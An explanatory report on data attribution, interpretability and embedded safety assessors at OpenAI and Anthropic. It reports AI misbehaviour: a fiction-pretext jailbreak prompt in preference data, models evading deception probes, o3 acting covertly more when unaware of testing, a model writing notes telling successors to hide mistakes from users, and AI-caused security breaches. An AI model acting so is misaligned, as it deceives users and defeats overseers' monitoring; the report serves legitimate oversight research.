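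The researchers ran the preference pairs through a model that had not yet undergone preference training, and used a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features to record which features were active in each response. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they combined features that tend to be active together into 814 groups. They also sorted the pairs by content into 512 groups, typically of about 400 pairs each, ignoring which response was preferred to avoid a circular result.

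They then calculated whether each group of features was more common in the preferred or the rejected responses. Suppose ten features relate to refusal. If the preferred response activates one of them and the rejected response activates six, the pair's score is (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5. If pairs about crime fiction average −0.3 and all other pairs average 0.02, the difference is −0.32. They would then predict that training will make the model less likely to refuse requests for crime fiction. Subtracting the average for the other pairs matters because preferred responses may be longer and therefore activate more features of every kind.

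To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs and measured which features became more or less common in its responses. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means no relationship. A second version of the method, which predicts how responses to a particular type of prompt will change, had a lower R² of 0.58, partly because each type often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

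An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was fairly favourable because the prompts came from Dolci itself and the same autoencoder measured both the predicted and the actual changes. The lower figure is also more relevant to rare and unexpected behaviours. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* argues that the method beats having a language model read the dataset, because the language model would have to guess what another model will learn. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, and simple alternatives have often done surprisingly well compared with interpretability methods.

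### Compliance with harmful requests

One prediction was that Dolci would make models more likely to answer harmful requests, and it did. Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful responses 9.0% of the time before preference training and 14.3% afterwards. Its average accuracy on 17 tests of reasoning and mathematics rose from 58.8% to 69.8%, so a developer who checked only general ability would have seen an improvement.

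The researchers traced the problem to pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. Many of the prompts used fiction as a pretext. In one pair, the prompt describes a world called "Cyberia" that has no ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI that has to find a dealer in an unnamed substance, and the preferred response complies.

To correct this, Bhalla and colleagues first used the model's activations to score how strongly each response resembled a refusal. They then tried several corrections. The simplest was to remove the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response scored highest relative to the preferred one, or about 13,000 pairs for Dolci.

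Another correction, reward shaping, keeps all the pairs but changes how much the model learns from each. Ordinary preference training of this kind minimises

loss = −log σ(βm)

where σ is the sigmoid function, β is a constant, and m is how much more the preferred response's log-probability has risen than the rejected one's since training began. Reward shaping adds a term:

loss = −log σ(βm + λ(s₁ − s₂))

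Here s₁ and s₂ are the refusal scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ is a negative number. The strength of a pair's effect on the model is proportional to one minus the sigmoid. At the start of training m is 0, so without the extra term every pair has a strength of 0.5. With λ at −2, a pair that favours compliance and has a score difference of −2 gets an extra term of 4, which reduces its strength to 0.018, so the model learns almost nothing from it. A pair that favours refusal by the same amount gets −4, which raises its strength to 0.982, nearly twice the usual value.

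The table shows the share of harmful responses across several safety tests. The 70-billion-parameter model used an older Ai2 dataset with 337,000 pairs.

| Model | Before preference training | Ordinary preference training | With 5% of pairs removed | With reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
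| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Both corrections worked on every model, and neither lowered average accuracy by more than about one percentage point compared with ordinary preference training. On two of the models, accuracy rose slightly with reward shaping.

However, the accuracy tests don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. After ordinary preference training, Olmo 3 7B complied with 98% of harmless requests in one test, compared with 93% with the pairs removed and 80% with reward shaping. A chatbot that refuses one harmless request in five would annoy many users, so removing pairs looks like the better choice for that model. On Olmo 3.1 32B, reward shaping reduced compliance only from 100% to 96%. The results for the smaller models are somewhat optimistic because Bhalla and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best.

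Retraining without the 13,000 pairs is good evidence that together they made the model less safe, but it doesn't show that any particular pair did. Removing only the "Cyberia" pair would almost certainly change nothing.

Interpretability's contribution here is less clear. Developers routinely test whether their models answer harmful requests, so Ai2 could have found the problem after training. A text classifier could then have picked out the pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal. The method's main advantage here is finding the problem earlier, which saves a training run.

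### Fan fiction about fish

The method has a larger advantage for behaviors that nobody would think to test. One group of prompts it flagged was for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred responses describe this in detail, while the rejected ones are polite refusals. After training on Dolci, models wrote such stories more enthusiastically.

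This is harmless, if unpleasant, but the same thing could happen with a dangerous behaviour that no one has thought of. It fits the earlier evidence that sparse autoencoders are better at suggesting possibilities than at detecting things people already know about.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to correct this and three other unexpected behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 test prompts for each:

| Behaviour | Before preference training | Ordinary preference training | Best correction |
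|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-fiction score, from 1 to 7 | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Invented web links on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Correctly naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |

The four corrections mostly failed. Only removing 9,732 pairs with links in the preferred response produced a statistically significant improvement, and it undid only about 15% of the increase in invented links. For the fan fiction, removing the whole group of prompts, about 0.3% of the data, left the score slightly higher than before.

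The researchers later found a much larger group of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data. The model had probably learned the genre there, and other preference pairs then made it more willing to write such stories. The researchers could discover this only because Ai2 had published the data for both stages.

The forum post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* suggests that the problem is widespread. In its experiments, fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B on a small sample of Ai2's data brought back many behaviours, even when the sample contained only examples about coding or reasoning. The post's best guess is that almost any such training puts the model into the role of an assistant, and that most of these behaviours come with the role rather than from a few responsible examples. Refusal was the main exception, which may explain why Bhalla and colleagues had so much more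 success with harmful requests than with fish.

If this is right, it limits data attribution in general, because even a perfect method can't identify the few examples responsible for a behaviour if no such examples exist.

### What carries over to frontier models

In Ai2's account of the study, Goodfire's researchers stress how much they relied on a fully open model. But they tested their predictions on Llama 3.1 8B, whose developer, Meta, keeps its pretraining data secret. For that test they needed only the model's weights, the data from the later training stages and a way to repeat the training. Every frontier lab has these for its own models, and the autoencoder took only 750 million tokens to train, so a lab could try the method on its own preference data fairly easily.

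One reason for doubt is that Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions only on the 8-billion-parameter model, though they tested corrections on models with up to 70 billion parameters. A larger model might learn subtler lessons from the same pairs.

A bigger problem is that frontier labs rely heavily on reinforcement learning, where the model writes new responses as it trains, so no complete list of them exists until training is over. The kind of preference training Bhalla and colleagues studied uses a fixed list of responses, which the developer can inspect in advance. Olmo 3 also goes through reinforcement learning after preference training, but the study stops before that stage, so it is unclear how many of the changes remain in the finished model.

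Part of the approach could still work. A lab could pause training now and then, compare the features in high-reward and low-reward responses, and look for anything unexpected. OpenAI's staff did something similar when they counted mentions of goblins, but they already knew which word to count. Bhalla and colleagues also ran a test with goblins. They inserted the word in 5% of the training examples, which led the model to mention goblins in about half of its responses, and then largely removed the behavior. However, they built the correction from examples of writing about goblins, so they mainly tested removing a known flaw.

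Goodfire plans to extend the method to reinforcement learning and has started building it into Silico, which costs $1,000 a month according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

There is no public sign that a frontier lab has used the method. Ai2's account, published three months after the paper, doesn't mention any developer changing its training because of the results, or any change to Dolci. Fixing the dataset would help everyone who trains on it, since the Llama models picked up the same flaws as Olmo.

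So far, the documented use is in research. *Where do LLM values come from*, which tracks changes in Olmo's values over the later stages of training, cites Goodfire's work as a good example of predicting the effects of training. Other groups are using the same open models for different kinds of attribution. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes two researchers who used influence functions to find which kinds of documents taught a model to interpret people's beliefs and emotions.

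### Creators, fact-checkers and courts

Many people who want attribution have no interest in improving a model. A novelist may want payment, a journalist may want to check a claim, and a judge may need to know whether a company used a book without permission.

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single attribution method can serve creators, readers, and the publishers, platforms and AI companies that stand between them. Even creators want different things. A creator who wants money might be satisfied with a blanket licence, which doesn't require anyone to trace particular answers, while one who wants a reputation as an expert needs their name next to the claim. Some people are both creators and users of AI, such as writers who want payment for their own work but illustrate it with AI-generated pictures.

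Wührl and colleagues propose that the groups involved negotiate separately for each use, such as fact-checking or help with creative writing. The groups would first agree on what attribution is for and which parts of an answer need it, such as information from a newspaper's exclusive but not a statement that grass is green. They would then build a system and test whether it meets those goals.

This is a sensible way to choose a method, because the methods fail in different ways. If an AI company paid for word-for-word matches, a website that had copied an article could earn as much as its author, and a writer whose ideas the model had paraphrased would get nothing. Getting companies to negotiate is difficult. Wührl and colleagues point out that large platforms have refused to, even when faced with legislation, and that commercial AI services don't disclose their training data. One of them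 works at Ai2, which does disclose its data, but the companies with the most money to pay creators do not.

A tool like OLMoTrace can show fact-checkers where a model may have picked up a false claim, which can help them study why it keeps repeating a particular myth. The tool is less useful for checking whether a claim is true, because a false claim can match a training document just as well as a true one, and an ordinary web search is more up to date.

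To find out whether a developer copied a book, a court needs access to the training data, and anyone can search Olmo's for the book. To decide how much the book contributed to the model's value, the court would need something closer to influence scores, and respectable methods can produce different scores. Attribution can't determine whether training on copyrighted work counts as fair use, which is unsettled in the United States.

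These uses could make the AI industry fairer and its products more trustworthy, but they would do little directly about large-scale risks. Paying a novelist doesn't make a model less likely to deceive its users or help with a cyberattack. The most plausible indirect benefit is that lawsuits and negotiations might force companies to open their training data, which safety researchers could then study. But creators mostly care about books, articles and pictures, which developers use mainly in pretraining. The increase in harmful responses came from preference pairs, where other AI models had largely chosen the better answer. Few creators would have a reason to sue over those, so a company could settle with every publisher and still keep the data that matters most for safety secret.

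## Goodfire and independent assessors inside developers

Goodfire could trace Olmo's behaviour because Ai2 publishes the model's training data. To study a frontier model, an outside company needs the developer's permission, which OpenAI gave Goodfire in November 2026. OpenAI signed agreements with three other organisations at the same time. By October 2026, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work inside Anthropic. Embedded assessors like these can use a method on the strongest models without persuading the developer to adopt it, but their findings reduce risk only if somebody acts on them.

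### Goodfire's search for customers

In February 2026, Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) gives a lower figure in its headline than in its text. It describes two lines of work at Goodfire. The first is scientific discovery, in which Goodfire examined an epigenetic model from Prima Mente and found a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, for Alzheimer's disease. The second is model design, which means changing what a model learns by acting on its internals, and which reduced hallucinations in one application.

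Neither line requires a frontier lab as a customer. In an online discussion in early 2026, Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, told a critic who had assumed otherwise that the leading labs were highly unlikely to be among the company's main buyers, and called them "terrible customers". He argued that any lab would want exclusive rights, so Goodfire could sell to only one of a few possible buyers, and the deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. A lab facing that bill would have a strong incentive to develop the technique itself, which is close to what it already does well. The best techniques would also probably require major changes to the lab's training software. Goodfire would struggle to help with those changes without revealing how the technique works, and after that the lab wouldn't need Goodfire.

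McGrath admitted that this left a problem, because a good alignment technique is "worthless unless actually deployed when it counts" and McGrath had not worked out how that would happen. McGrath therefore declined to promise that Goodfire would never sell to a leading lab. The company might want to sell such labs monitoring tools, which seemed almost certainly benign, or techniques that help with alignment and improve capabilities only slightly.

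The critic wondered how investors expected to make money without frontier labs, and guessed that one of those labs would eventually buy Goodfire. Within the year, OpenAI explored doing so. That summer, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, including the break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. The Chinese technology site IT之家, summarising the report, adds that a senior OpenAI executive proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, four times its February valuation, or making another commercial arrangement. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and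 had several developers as customers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee who argues that individual neurons are mostly understandable.

McGrath was therefore right that a lab would want Goodfire to itself, since an acquisition is the most exclusive kind of deal. But OpenAI bought the expertise rather than trying to copy it. A company in an emergency has less time to build its own version, which fits Nanda's point that labs use whatever is ready when a problem arises. Most of Goodfire's earlier commercial work, such as its monitoring for Rakuten and on Baseten, involved models customers could run themselves. A security failure seems to have done more than ordinary sales to bring Goodfire into a frontier lab.

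If Goodfire had accepted, OpenAI would have decided which of Goodfire's methods other developers could use. Anthropic, which had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, might have lost a supplier to its main competitor. By staying independent, Goodfire keeps its methods available to everyone, but it has to keep finding customers who can pay for them.

### Training against interpretability measurements

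The same online discussion was mainly about whether Goodfire's plans could make AI more dangerous. McGrath had described current training as expensive guesswork, in which a developer trains a model, tests it, adjusts the training and starts again. McGrath wanted developers to measure and correct what a model is learning during training.

Suppose the measurement is a probe for deception, and the developer rewards the model for keeping the probe's score low. The model could become honest, or it could learn to represent deception in a way the probe doesn't recognise. The score would be low in both cases, so the developer could no longer use it to tell the two apart. The critic thought that the existing cycle of training and testing provides some of the best assurance available because nobody optimises the model's internals to look good. A company that sold such optimisation would probably make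 interpretability harder for everyone.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of every 100 training runs produce a deceptive model, and that a probe flags 18 of those 20 and no honest ones. A developer who uses the probe only to test finished models discards 18 and keeps 82, of which 2 (2.4%) are deceptive. Suppose the developer instead trains against the probe, and half of the 18 models it would have flagged become honest while the other half learn to evade it. The developer then keeps all 100 models, of which 11 are deceptive (the 9 that evade the probe and the 2 it would have missed anyway). Training against the probe almost halves the number of deceptive models produced, but the developer has no way to distinguish the remaining 11 from the honest ones.

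The usual answer is to keep some measurements out of training. If a second probe, held back this way, still caught 90% of the 11 deceptive models, about 1 of the remaining 90 models would be deceptive, or 1.2%. This is better than testing alone, and the developer would also discard fewer expensive training runs. But a model that has learned to hide deception from one probe may also hide it from similar probes. If the second probe caught nothing, 11% of the models would still be deceptive.

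McGrath largely accepted the danger, and said he would endorse such training in a risky situation like a frontier training run only after someone had found a strong solution. The critic agreed that holding measurements back might help and wanted researchers to find out how well it works. The two sides disagreed less about the theory than about whether a company with products to sell would wait for the answer. The critic also distrusted Goodfire because it had asked employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, some of them secret. McGrath replied that Goodfire no longer included such agreements in its default paperwork.

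Goodfire's work at OpenAI brings this dispute closer to a frontier training run. Goodfire will monitor training and help to correct unwanted behaviour, which it can do without rewarding the model for its probe scores. If a probe leads staff to faulty training examples and they delete them, the model has had little opportunity to learn to evade the probe. If staff try one correction after another and keep whichever lowers the probe's score, pressure to evade it still builds up, but more slowly than if the model were rewarded directly. OpenAI would therefore be sensible to keep some of its interpretability tests away from the people who adjust the training.

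### What an audit needs

Outsiders have tested frontier models for years, usually close to release. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, including tests of GPT-5 for skills such as hacking and deception. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a nearly finished model is not enough. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. According to Apollo, the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

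Assessors with more access can address some of these problems. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that o3 took covert actions 24.2% of the time when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, up from 13.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A customer who can only send prompts and read answers can't run this experiment. Apollo argues that outside assessors also need access to activations, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

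Anthropic tested the value of access more directly in 2025. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models score a model's answers during training. They first trained the language model on invented documents about reward models' supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases and to conceal this. The model also exploited other biases that it had encountered only in the documents.

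Four teams who knew none of this had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. They used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to get around the model's concealment. The fourth team could only query the model, as a customer would, and did not identify the objective.

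This is some of the best evidence that auditors need more than ordinary access, but it has several weaknesses. Only one of the four teams lacked the weights and data. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. Researchers had also put less effort into methods for auditing a model through conversation alone than into methods that use its internals. A team with better prompts, or with AI agents holding thousands of conversations, might have succeeded without the weights and data. But someone with a real reason to worry about a hidden objective would probably face a more capable model that is better at concealing it.

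The experiment also doesn't show how much the weights helped apart from the training data, since the three successful teams had both. The data included documents that described the supposed biases, so an auditor who found them would have had most of the answer. In Anthropic's later experiment with AI agents and a verbaliser, access to the relevant data was enough without any interpretability tool. A dangerous objective that arose by accident would probably leave less obvious evidence in the data, so examining the model's internals could be more useful in that case.

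Audits are a good use for methods that are too slow for production, such as verbalisers. Auditors also don't have to convince the engineers who run the served model that a method won't break anything. Interpretability and data attribution could therefore become useful to assessors several years before either is efficient or reliable enough to run all the time.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, whose work differs considerably:

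| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people for four months) | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, related training data, monitoring records, approved staff | The public, in two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Answers from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | The public, after redactions |
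| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | A board committee in full; the public for released models only |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Internal models and systems, including signals from training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

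In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says its team will ask whether training rewards a model for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has already found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had started writing notes that advised later versions of itself to hide mistakes from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

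Whether training rewarded subversion is a question of data attribution, even if Apollo never calculates an influence function. To answer it, Apollo's researchers can look at reinforcement learning transcripts alongside the rewards the model received. OpenAI's staff used much the same kind of evidence to trace the goblins, but outside researchers have almost never had it for a frontier model.

Assessors probably can't read all of it. Six people working full-time for 17 weeks have about 4,100 hours, enough to read 49,000 transcripts at five minutes each if they do nothing else, and a large training run probably produces far more. When METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had six days on site and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt saying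 the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Better ways to choose which transcripts to read would help a good deal, and Anthropic has already used sparse autoencoders for this during the training of Mythos Preview.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the publication terms at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

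Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. Transluce's staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks from early December. They can read the models' raw written reasoning and may request more access, which OpenAI can refuse. Transluce accepts no payment for the work, though OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often a company's most capable. The public would learn of a problem in one of these models only if OpenAI disclosed it or it also appeared in a released model. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which at least gives people outside the research staff a chance to act on them. The two organisations plan a longer assessment of about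 eight weeks in early 2027, which would also examine how test results affect release decisions.

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced task centres on activations, and the only one that reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may be good for safety, since the people who receive the findings can change the training immediately, but it offers the public little independent evidence. Apollo, METR and Transluce have clearer duties to publish, but their announced access consists mostly of text, data and answers from models. An interpretability researcher would want an independent audit to combine free use of the model's internals with a public report, and OpenAI has not clearly given anyone that combination.

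### The dispute over access

Critics quickly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx also objected, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved, and must inform the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved may know what the assessors are missing.

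Some of the strongest criticism came from people who had recently worked on safety at OpenAI. The company had fired three of them, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, but nobody had a good answer. People who have just lost their jobs may judge a company harshly, but they also know more than most about what its employees can see. Mowshowitz adds that the firings could make remaining staff more reluctant to talk to assessors.

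OpenAI says the limits exist because it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and because nobody has yet established standards for embedded assessments. It can withhold information that is technically infeasible to share or that would endanger its intellectual property. Assessors can ask to speak to additional employees, and OpenAI says it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, says the assessors have access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

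The disagreement spread to one of the assessors in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) explains that this part is reinforcement learning. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence ongoing negotiations. Chen said the assessors had the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it is difficult to judge who is right.

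The scope strongly affects what Apollo can conclude. Suppose examples in supervised fine-tuning taught a model to hide its errors, and reinforcement learning merely strengthened the habit. An assessor with access only to the reinforcement learning stage could see the habit grow without finding its source. This happened with the fish stories that Bhalla and colleagues first traced to Olmo's preference data. Researchers at Nightingale expect Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

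### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic had announced a more generous arrangement a month before OpenAI's. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team about anything else as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.

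The publication rights are also stronger. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This is a considerable change from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the participating developers shared their most capable internal models but approved which non-public information METR could disclose. According to CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted significant control over publication during the negotiations that autumn.

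METR is the only assessor with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers. In the lowest, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Assessors in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Apollo's publication rights at OpenAI look most like the middle tier's.

Good publication rights don't guarantee that the public sees the evidence behind an assessment. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be a legitimate reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about the evidence they can't see. This is better than having only Anthropic's word.

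For interpretability, the restriction on sharing details of the model architecture could matter more than the rules on publication. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks because assessors may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when they are important enough. An assessor can use Anthropic's existing probes and verbalisers without knowing much about the architecture, but normally needs to know which layers the model has and how they fit together to build a new tool or check whether the existing ones miss something. Without that information, METR could end up relying on Anthropic's tools to check Anthropic's claims.

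Anthropic also requires assessors to be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess. Goodfire would struggle to meet this standard at Anthropic, which owns a small stake in it. It is also not an ideal independent assessor of OpenAI, which recently offered to buy it and might make another offer. Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce have fewer such conflicts but less money to develop new interpretability methods. One solution would be for companies like Goodfire to build the tools and for nonprofits to use them.

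### Access by consent and access by law

All of these arrangements are voluntary. The developer chooses its assessors and can narrow their assignment or decline to renew it. An assessor with a useful interpretability method only has to persuade the developer to give it access to the model. This is often easier than persuading the developer to adopt the method, since a temporary team doesn't interfere with the product. But the developer has the least reason to agree when it expects the assessor to find something embarrassing.

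A law could remove that choice, and the European Union has gone furthest towards one. Its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires state-of-the-art tests for risks such as loss of human control. According to *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, the code's definition of adequate access for a developer's own evaluators includes written reasoning and, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next words). Apollo Research and its partner on the proposal, AVERI, want outside evaluators to get the same access as internal ones unless the company can show that this is unnecessary. They also want outside evaluators to have access to any tools the company uses to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. They suggest that the EU could do this by issuing guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art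 access. That would probably be quicker than passing a new law, though developers could easily dispute what "as appropriate" requires.

The AI Act itself gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, request access to it through an API or further technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It could therefore appoint an organisation like Apollo to examine a model, even if the developer would not have chosen that organisation.

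American rules rely more on disclosure and agreement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the document required by California's law on frontier AI, setting out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Outsiders can compare the company's conduct with its promises, but the document doesn't entitle them to examine a model. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a White House agreement to have independent evaluations. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under this agreement, so the agreement may be one reason the assessments exist, though OpenAI still sets their terms.

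Government testing institutes have technical staff and can handle secret information, which answers some of the developers' objections to outsiders. So far they too have mostly depended on the developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with the two institutes as voluntary. When the British institute tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could recognise an evaluation, it questioned the model without using its activations. In 2026, the Trump administration signed an executive order on government oversight of models before release, and OpenAI said it would let regulators review its latest models. A review before release doesn't necessarily examine a model's internals, and it comes too late for problems that arise during internal use. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* reports that the government has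 discussed acquiring part of OpenAI, which would give it a financial interest in a company it reviews.

Legal access would make assessors less dependent on a developer's goodwill, but they would still need the developer's help. Training data is little use without records of how the company used it, and activations are hard to interpret without someone who can explain the model's design. A reluctant developer could comply with every request slowly and literally. Assessors also can't repair a model themselves. If they find that a model learned to deceive people because of a reward used in training, the developer has to change the training, and is more likely to do so if it trusts the assessors' method.

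Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. Law could make the largest difference here. If Apollo reports that it can't tell whether OpenAI's training encouraged subversion, the voluntary agreement allows Apollo to explain why, but OpenAI can continue as before. A regulator could require the developer to provide the missing evidence before it trains or releases a stronger model. Refusing access would then delay the developer, giving it a reason to let assessors use whichever methods could settle the question.
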